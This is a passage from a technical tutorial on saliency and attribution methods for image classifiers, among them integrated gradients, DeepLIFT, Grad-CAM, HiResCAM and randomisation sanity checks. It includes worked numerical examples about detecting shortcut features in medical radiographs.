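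The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately. Here the marker adds 3 to the ReLU's input and the lesion adds −1. The rule averages the effect of each over the two possible orders:

| | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, +3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2.5 |
| Lesion, −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −0.5 |

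The marker's total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the lesion's is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, so the map now includes the marker.

This averaging comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Calculating it for an image means switching the pixels one by one from their reference values to their actual values, recording each change in the score, and averaging each pixel's changes over every possible order. The result is (0.5, 0.5) for both the toy classifier and the minimum. RevealCancel applies the same idea to two groups of contributions at each neuron, which takes far less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and that a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The partly switched images may also be unlike anything in the training data.

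Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, with one label that required two short patterns to be present together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the required patterns a total contribution of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. They kept Rescale in the convolutional layers because RevealCancel can assign contributions there to noise that never activates a neuron.

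Another test used maps to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase so that a handwritten 8 would turn into a 3 or a 6. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel was the most effective. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation wasn't common in that network. So a method that does better in the toy example may not do better on real images.

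### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, calculates the attribution of pixel i as

IGi(x) = (xi − x'i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂xi (x' + α · (x − x')) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference image x' to the real image x. With a black reference, the intermediate images are darker versions of the radiograph. The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to the pixel along this line, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because multiplying the two and summing over all pixels gives the total change in the score.

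For the toy classifier, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The score there is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α), which equals 2α up to α = 0.5 and 1 afterwards. Both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so

IG1 = IG2 = 1 · (∫ from 0 to 0.5 of 1 dα + ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5.

On a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

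IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x'i) · (1/m) · sum over k = 1, ..., m of ∂F/∂xi (x' + (k/m) · (x − x')).

With m = 5, the toy classifier has a slope of 1 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 and 0 at the other three points. Each pixel receives 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%. They advise comparing the total with the actual difference in score and adding steps if the two don't match. Passing this check shows that the integral is accurate, but not that the reference image suits the question.

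For min(x1, x2) with the marker at 3 and the lesion at 1, the lesion is the smaller value along the entire line. Integrated gradients therefore give (0, 1), as Rescale does, which hides the marker. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between this result and the Shapley value "somewhat subjective". The Shapley value is more useful when searching for shortcuts, since removing either feature reduces the score to zero, though the choice may be subjective when dividing a cost.

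Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, using a black image as the reference. The map concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with negative values inside them and positive values around their edges. They concluded that the network focuses on the edges. But with a black reference, a negative value means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average. For a dark haemorrhage, this could simply mean that the network responds to darkness.

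### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by stating properties, or axioms, that an attribution should have:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the reference differ in one pixel and their scores differ, that pixel has a non-zero attribution. A second part, also known as the dummy axiom, gives zero to any pixel on which the function never depends.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input have the same attributions.
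- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the output, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the reference, their attributions are equal.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity when the output is saturated.

Implementation invariance matters for shortcuts because two networks with identical outputs rely on exactly the same features. If their maps differ, at least one of the maps is misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks:

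f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They differ only in where they subtract the 1, and their outputs always agree. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both return 1. The results below use an all-zero reference.

| Method | Map for f | Map for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias relevance shared among inputs in proportion to their contributions | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
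| LRP, basic rule with a share for the biases | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so Rescale halves everything that passes through. In g, the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, and the inner one reduces only the contribution of x1. Rescale thus depends on the intermediate values, which differ between the two networks. The paper explains the failure by saying that the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences. The rule does hold for a chain of one-input steps, because the intermediate differences cancel, but it can fail where a neuron combines several inputs.

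The last row shows an exception to the claim about LRP. In ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function, so it passes this test. However, its pixel values sum to 2, while the score is 1. DeepLIFT also doesn't fail in every case. Merging a batch normalisation layer with the convolution next to it doesn't change the map under the Linear and Rescale rules, because the multiplier for consecutive weighted sums is the product of their separate multipliers.

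### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their axioms leave hardly any alternative to integrated gradients. Path methods integrate the gradient along a route from the reference to the image, straight or not. Citing an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project, they first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. They then claimed that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Later work found errors in both steps.

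In the economic theorem, the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and no participant pays a negative share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to image classifiers, because class scores can fall as well as rise. Its counterexample uses a path that doubles back, for instance by brightening a pixel, darkening it and brightening it again. Attributions computed along such a path satisfy all four axioms, but a pixel's attribution can be negative even if brightening that pixel never lowers the score.

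Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as pixels move from their reference values towards their actual values. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that average attributions computed along paths that never double back. They extend the result to ReLU networks under additional conditions. The Shapley value is also such an average, so integrated gradients isn't the only method that satisfies all four axioms.

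The symmetry axiom doesn't single out the straight line either. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) constructs a path method that uses the straight line wherever the axiom applies and a different path elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) complete the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by adding an axiom called affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, changing an input's units, such as storing pixels from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, must not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

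Another of their results requires proportionality instead of assuming a path. If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the reference is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the input's value. They admit that this requirement seems more natural for investors than for a model's inputs. They compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the score x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, with both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value divides the score equally, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

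Other researchers have changed the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows geodesics, the shortest paths in a curved geometry. Both papers argue that their paths preserve symmetry too. In medical images, the path may matter less than the reference. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared maps with lesions outlined by experts in three kinds of medical images. With a black reference, the guided path and the straight line had the same average scores to two decimal places, but changing the reference image changed the scores considerably.

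No uniqueness theorem determines which reference image to use. A later impossibility theorem shows that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to reveal how a model responds to changes in a feature.

### What the reference image hides

Both methods calculate a pixel's attribution as a product in which one factor is the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value. The attribution is therefore zero wherever the two values are equal. With a black reference, a black border or black padding gets zero attribution, no matter how much the model uses it.

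Suppose a classifier has learned that sick patients' films have black borders. Its score is s = x · (1 − b), where x is the brightness of the lesion and b the brightness of the border. For a sick patient with x = 1 and b = 0, the score is 1, and painting the border white would lower it to 0. Integrated gradients give these attributions:

| Reference | Score on reference | Lesion | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
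| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row satisfies completeness, yet the map with the black reference does not show the shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the score on the reference is close to zero, and the black image passes this check. It would fail with a simpler model, s = 1 − b, which gives it a disease score of 1, suspiciously high for a blank image.

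Another reason a near-zero score isn't enough is that tiny, deliberately chosen changes can give an ordinary photograph a score of zero for a class. If that photograph were the reference, its own content would appear in the map. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore want a reference image without any signal, and suggest a black image or random noise.

Preprocessing can change which shade a reference of zeros represents. Many pipelines subtract the dataset's average brightness from each image, which makes an array of zeros grey instead of black. Pixels of that grey then get no attribution, and black borders become visible in the map. Anyone who reports a zero reference should also report the preprocessing.

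The usual reference images have different weaknesses. Blurring the image leaves large uniform areas almost unchanged, so the map shows the edges of a border but not its interior. A small, sharp letter differs strongly from its blurred version and can receive a large attribution. Random noise differs from the image nearly everywhere, but the map varies with the noise, and few classifiers were trained on anything like it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses several of these choices for image classifiers and the assumptions behind them.

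Geiger and colleagues tested references on chest radiographs, brain scans and manometry images, which record pressure in the oesophagus. The table shows the share of total attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest radiographs | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
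| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average healthy image | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The generated version, a counterfactual image that shows the same patient without the disease, had the lowest share in all three columns. A black reference did much better than a blurred one on brain scans but worse on chest radiographs. One likely reason is that the area around the head is already black, so a black reference cannot give it any attribution, which improves the score.

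These figures measure localisation, not faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness by replacing the most important pixels and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. As a control, they used a map built to have no attribution outside the experts' regions. It didn't perform well on any of the datasets. Either the classifiers used information outside those regions or the replacements made their outputs unreliable, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

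A healthy counterfactual is also a doubtful baseline for finding shortcuts. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the counterfactual differs from the original only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels receive zero attribution. This is their aim, but a marker present in both images would also receive zero, even if the classifier depended on it. A generator that had learned to associate the marker with disease might remove it, and the marker could then appear in the map, so the result depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

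### Averages over references and over noise

Expected gradients is a method that averages integrated gradients over many reference images from the training data instead of using a single reference. The attributions then sum to the model's score for the image minus its average score for the references. Lundstrom and colleagues state this form of completeness for any distribution of references. Researchers have used the method to look for shortcuts in COVID-19 models.

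Suppose the references for the toy classifier are healthy films, half of them with the marker. For another healthy film with the marker, the marker's attribution is 1 when the reference lacks it and 0 when the reference has it. The average is 0.5, which is also the difference between this film's score and the references' average score. The marker becomes fainter in the map as it becomes more common in the references, and it disappears if every reference has it in the same place.

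Averaging many chest radiographs into one baseline produces a blurred image unlike any real patient's, whereas expected gradients compares the image with real radiographs and averages the resulting maps. The intermediate images may still be unrealistic, since they superimpose two patients' anatomy. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. A search for shortcuts would then produce false positives, which are a smaller problem than missed shortcuts if an intervention test follows.

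Gradient SHAP estimates expected gradients by sampling. For each sample, it picks a random reference and a random point on the line from that reference to the image, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the image and the reference. Some implementations also add noise to the image. Using 200 samples takes as many gradient calculations as integrated gradients with 200 steps. Despite the method's name, its results don't always equal the Shapley values. For example, if every reference is zero, the result for the function min(x, y) at (3, 1) approaches (0, 1), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

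SmoothGrad addresses sharp fluctuations in the slopes of deep networks by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image instead of over references. It can use plain gradients or, as Lundstrom and colleagues describe it, integrated gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks, there may be no fixed limit on how much attributions change relative to a small change in the image. For example, if a function returns the minimum of two pixel values, integrated gradients assign everything to the second pixel at (1.01, 1) and everything to the first at (1, 1.01). Averaging over noise larger than this gap gives each pixel about half of the attribution.

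SmoothGrad with plain gradients doesn't fix saturation. At (1, 1), the toy classifier has non-zero slopes only if noise lowers the sum of the two pixels by more than 1. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 per pixel, this happens in about 1 of 5,000 noisy copies, so the map stays almost blank.

### References for radiographs

Black areas of a radiograph can carry information. Air is dark, bone and fluid are lighter, and a metal marker is nearly white. In a pneumothorax, air collects outside the lung, so the sign of disease may be a dark area or, as Geiger and colleagues note, a missing lung boundary. A black reference gives little attribution to the dark area and none to a black border, while a white reference gives almost none to the white letter of a laterality marker. For a first search, it is sensible to compute both maps and look at them separately, because attributions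 of opposite sign can cancel in an average.

Real films are a better reference for asking why the model scored this patient higher than others. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by deciding what to measure differences against. References for testing whether a model uses signs of a particular hospital should include films of healthy patients from other hospitals. If all the references come from the same hospital as the image, they share its markers and borders, and the map will omit much of the effect these have on the score.

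If a marker is a suspected shortcut, the reference can be the same radiograph with only the marker edited out. All other pixels then receive zero attribution, and by completeness the attributions of the marker's pixels sum to the score with the marker minus the score without it. An intervention test gives the same total with only two runs of the network and no heat map.

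## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) calculates attributions for the cells of a late convolutional layer's feature maps, whereas DeepLIFT and integrated gradients trace the class score back to the pixels. The resulting map is coarse, often only 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 values, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. The method needs no reference image and takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

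### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean. One fully connected layer then adds up the means, using a weight wk for feature map k. If each map has Z cells, the score without its bias is

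S = sum over k of wk · (1/Z) · sum over cells of Ak(cell),

where Ak(cell) is the activation. Changing the order of the sums gives

S = (1/Z) · sum over cells of M(cell), with M(cell) = sum over k of wk · Ak(cell).

M is the class activation map. The mean of its cells is the class score minus the bias, so apart from the bias and a constant factor, the cells sum to the score, as completeness requires.

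Networks such as VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the last convolution, so they have no single weight per feature map. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and retrained the networks, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Retraining also creates a different model, which doesn't help someone auditing the original.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoid retraining in *Grad-CAM* by using the average gradient of the score over each feature map as its weight:

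αk = (1/Z) · sum over cells of ∂S/∂Ak(cell)

map(cell) = ReLU(sum over k of αk · Ak(cell)).

Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map by filling the space between cells with weighted averages of the nearest values. In networks with the final layers that CAM requires, such as ResNets and DenseNets, the gradient is wk/Z in every cell, and so is its average. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. The division has no visible effect once software scales the colours.

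For example, a classifier might have two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 responds to letters and map 2 to clear lung. The pneumonia score is 4 times the mean of map 1 minus 2 times the mean of map 2, so its gradient is 1 in every cell of map 1 and −0.5 in every cell of map 2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
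| 1 · map 1 − 0.5 · map 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1 and 1.5, so the score is 4 − 3 = 1, which is also the sum of the third row. The final map correctly marks the letter at the top left, but it sums to 3 rather than 1, so the ReLU has broken completeness.

### Where averaging misleads

A network without global average pooling can give the same feature different weights in different places. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map, so it can highlight a cell that lowers the score. Suppose one feature map has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (−1, 1, 1, 1). The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the first cell a value of +2, the highest on the map. But the activation times the local gradient there is −4. If the score is the sum of these products, removing that activation would raise the score from −4 to 0.

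Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and hide a shortcut. With gradients (1, −1, −1, −1), the first cell produces the entire score of 4, but Grad-CAM weights it by the average gradient, −0.5. This gives the cell a value of −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. This could happen if a network counted a letter as evidence of disease only in the corner where one hospital puts its marker.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified the problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

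map(cell) = ReLU(sum over k of ∂S/∂Ak(cell) · Ak(cell)).

If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and each cell's value in the HiResCAM map before the ReLU equals what the cell adds to the score. Draelos and Carin don't guarantee this for networks with more fully connected layers. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to feature maps instead of pixels, so saturation affects it too. If the remaining layers computed the toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) from two cells, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would both be blank when both cells are 1.

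In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. An auditor who had only the Grad-CAM maps might have reported a shortcut that didn't exist. Draelos and Carin picked these examples to illustrate the error, so the examples don't show how common it is. On photographs, Grad-CAM matched object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM did (for one network, the average overlap was 31.8% against 29.1%), but Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a measure of faithfulness.

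Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested both methods independently in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a VGG-type network with some weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect its output. They then made images with one animal in this strip and another of the same kind above it. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49%. On one set of 100 images, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% and HiResCAM averaged 0.0%.

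However, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of it had no effect on the output. Each cell in the last layer depends on a patch of the image much larger than the cell, but the enlarged map shows the cell's value only around its own position. A marker halfway down the image could therefore change the score but appear further up on the map. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, not to the pixels underneath them.

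The two methods give the same result at the last convolutional layer if global average pooling follows it, because all gradients within a feature map are then equal. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found almost no difference between them on MobileNetV2 and attributed this to the network's small 7 × 7 grid. A more likely reason is that the standard MobileNetV2 uses global average pooling.

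### Resolution, layers and Guided Grad-CAM

On an image 224 pixels wide, the cells of a 14 × 14 grid are 16 pixels wide, and those of a 7 × 7 grid are 32 pixels wide. If the image is a radiograph showing a field 35 cm across, the cells are 2.5 cm and 5 cm wide. A small marker can share a cell with the shoulder or the edge of a lung, and the map then has one value for both. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a similar limit on photographs, where 14 × 14 maps missed thin bicycles.

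Interpolation makes the map smooth but doesn't add information. In *Digital pathology of the living brain*, the HiResCAM maps for a network that diagnoses ADHD from brain scans have 6 × 7 × 5 values, which software enlarges to 49 × 58 × 47, or about 640 points for every calculated value. HiResCAM preserves the resolution of the feature map, though the paper credits it with preserving "full spatial resolution".

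Zhou and colleagues got a finer grid by removing layers from GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, before retraining it. The grid grew from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, and the error rate for locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network classified images less accurately.

Users can also apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers, because these respond to local details such as edges. Averaging the gradients may also do more harm there, since they can differ between cells even in a network that ends in global average pooling. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefineCAM, which combines maps from several layers. RefineCAM did best on a metric that the same team developed using synthetic images with known attributions.

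Guided Grad-CAM is meant to add detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. The coarse map selects a region, and guided backpropagation supplies the edges in it. However, Selvaraju and colleagues show that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". If a letter and a rib lie in the same bright cell, sharp outlines of both may appear even though only one raised the score. Wang and colleagues add that guided backpropagation cannot identify negative influences, so it does not restore what Grad-CAM's ReLU removes.

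### Evidence against the class

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to discard negative values because these often belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, the error rate for locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Discarding negative values makes sense for locating an object, but a search for shortcuts needs them as well.

If an outpatient clinic's marker appears mostly on healthy patients' films, the classifier may learn to lower the pneumonia score when the marker is present. The marker could then cause a missed diagnosis in a sick outpatient, but it would not appear on the pneumonia map. The ReLU can also hide positive evidence, because it is applied after the feature maps are summed. In the 2 × 2 example, the letter at the bottom right adds 1 to the score, but the clear lung in the same cell subtracts 2, so the cell is blank.

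Selvaraju and colleagues also propose mapping the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, this gives 1 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* applies a related idea to spinal radiographs, showing clinicians one map for "fracture" and another for "no fracture". For a classifier with two softmax outputs, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a signed map of that difference suits an audit better than a positive map of one score.

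### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing their maps with occlusion maps. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps for each of 2,510 photographs and averaged the results. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps order the locations identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
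| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities backwards | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but the agreement is weak. If the reported figure is Spearman's coefficient, the usual rank correlation, its square gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 6% for Grad-CAM and 3% for guided backpropagation.

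Occlusion is also an imperfect standard because its maps depend on patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 based on appearance, as a compromise between a sharp and a smooth picture. The low correlation could therefore come from errors in either map. Either way, a bright cell is a reason to test a region, but its brightness is a poor guide to how far the score would fall if the region were covered.

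These maps are quick to compute, which is a good reason to use them to choose what to test. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer classification, HiResCAM took 2 hours for 87 microscope slides, while occlusion had taken 3.3 days.

### Variants

Most variants change how the feature maps are weighted. The last column of the table gives Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results for the strip that could not affect the output.

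| Variant | What it changes | Share of map in the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | – | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients only | 28.8% |
| XGrad-CAM | Gives gradients more weight where activations are large | 23.8% |
| Score-CAM | Uses the score after masking the image with the feature map | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | Uses the relative fall in score after deleting the feature map | 21.0% |
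| Opti-CAM | Searches for weights that maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7% |
| HiResCAM | Multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell | 0.0% |
| LayerCAM | As HiResCAM, but sets negative gradients to zero | Not tested |
| Element-wise Grad-CAM | As HiResCAM, but sets negative products to zero before adding them up | Not tested |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't need gradients, but they run the network once for every feature map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that they typically take hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based versions. Both methods still apply one weight to each whole feature map, so they can't show that the network uses a feature in one place and ignores it in another.

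*Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses only positive gradients and reports poor results when negative ones are included. Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that leaving out negative gradients explains nearly all of the method's advantage. In their tests, the coefficients in its formula were close to 0.5 for most cells, so they hardly changed the map. In the example with gradients (−1, 1, 1, 1), setting the negative gradient to zero raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75 and the wrong value in the first cell from +2 to +3.

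Lerma and Lucas also found software that calls its method Grad-CAM but uses only positive gradients, and other versions that start from the softmax probability instead of the class score. A report of a Grad-CAM result should therefore state the software, the layer and the output the method starts from.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM software arranges their patch vectors in a grid and treats each vector component as one feature map. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid. The grid leaves out the class token, an extra vector with no position in the image, from which many of these networks compute the class scores.

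Grad-CAM can produce a blank map when applied to the wrong layer of a vision transformer. After the last attention layer, the patch vectors can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are all zero if the classifier uses only that token. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the first normalisation layer in the last block of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer. This layer comes before the attention step, so the patches still affect the result.

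In a vision transformer, a patch vector's position is a less reliable guide to where its information came from than in a convolutional network, because attention can move information between any two patches. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each patch vector was to the class token in breast ultrasound images. The most similar patches sometimes lay outside the lesion even when the diagnosis was right, whereas the highest-scoring regions of a ResNet-50 tended to overlap the lesion. Bai and colleagues interpret this as reliance on the background, but a background patch vector may also hold information that attention has copied from the lesion. Changing the background pixels while leaving the lesion intact would help to separate the two explanations. If the background vectors only store information from the lesion, they don't make the score depend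 on the background pixels.

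## Whether the map depends on the trained model

A map can reveal a shortcut only if it changes with what the network has learned. Suppose one network has learned to detect a hospital's marker, and another with the same architecture has random weights. If a method produces the same map of a radiograph for both networks, the map contains no information about the shortcut, however clearly it outlines the marker. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem.

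### The two randomisation tests

In the parameter randomisation test, researchers compute an image's map for the trained network and then replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values. They recompute the map and compare it with the original. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

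In the data randomisation test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorising the images, so it classifies new images at chance level. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained with the real diagnoses, the maps don't explain anything about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

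Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using three measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels when ranked by attribution, either signed or absolute. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches at the same position in both maps, and equals 1 if the maps are identical. The third measure is the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

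"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 steps. It also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). It shuffled labels only for the small networks, so the label-shuffling results are weaker evidence about large medical classifiers.

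Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. The guided backpropagation map did change visibly with shuffled labels, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The rank correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird in one photograph was still recognisable after several more steps of randomisation.

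Grad-CAM's pass depends on the choice of measure, because on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation. The result for guided backpropagation is also weaker than it first appeared. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the code that kept its maps identical when early layers were randomised. Their own guided backpropagation maps did change at that stage, but randomising the last layer still had no effect.

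### Edge detectors and outlines

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. People often expect a classifier to use an object's edges, so a viewer can easily mistake an edge image for an explanation.

An untrained network with one convolutional filter can produce a map that outlines edges. Suppose the filter is 3 × 3 with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row, and the score is the sum of the filter's outputs after a ReLU. A pixel's gradient is then the sum of the filter weights at the surrounding positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, all nine positions are in the same state, so the weights cancel and the gradient is 0. Where the image darkens from left to right, some positions are inactive and nearby pixels have a gradient of 3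 or −3, so the map outlines the edge. On a radiograph, a map like this would outline the ribs and the laterality marker whether or not the network used them.

Gradient times input keeps the outline of an image for a simpler reason. In an example with four pixels, the two of black film have a value of 0 and the two of a white letter have a value of 1.

| | Film | Film | Letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
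| Trained gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Trained gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Random gradient | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Random gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

If the map shows absolute values, the letter stands out in both cases. Only the signs show that the network has changed, so an auditor who uses this method should keep the signs.

### Rules that pass on only positive contributions

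Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of LRP also fail the parameter randomisation test, and explained why. For a given image, an LRP rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix. Each column contains the shares that one neuron gives to its inputs. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, no share is negative, and each neuron's shares sum to 1.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first input and 0.3 to the second, and the second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. The relevance for pneumonia starts at the first neuron and the relevance for effusion at the second.

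| Layers passed | Relevance for pneumonia | Relevance for effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

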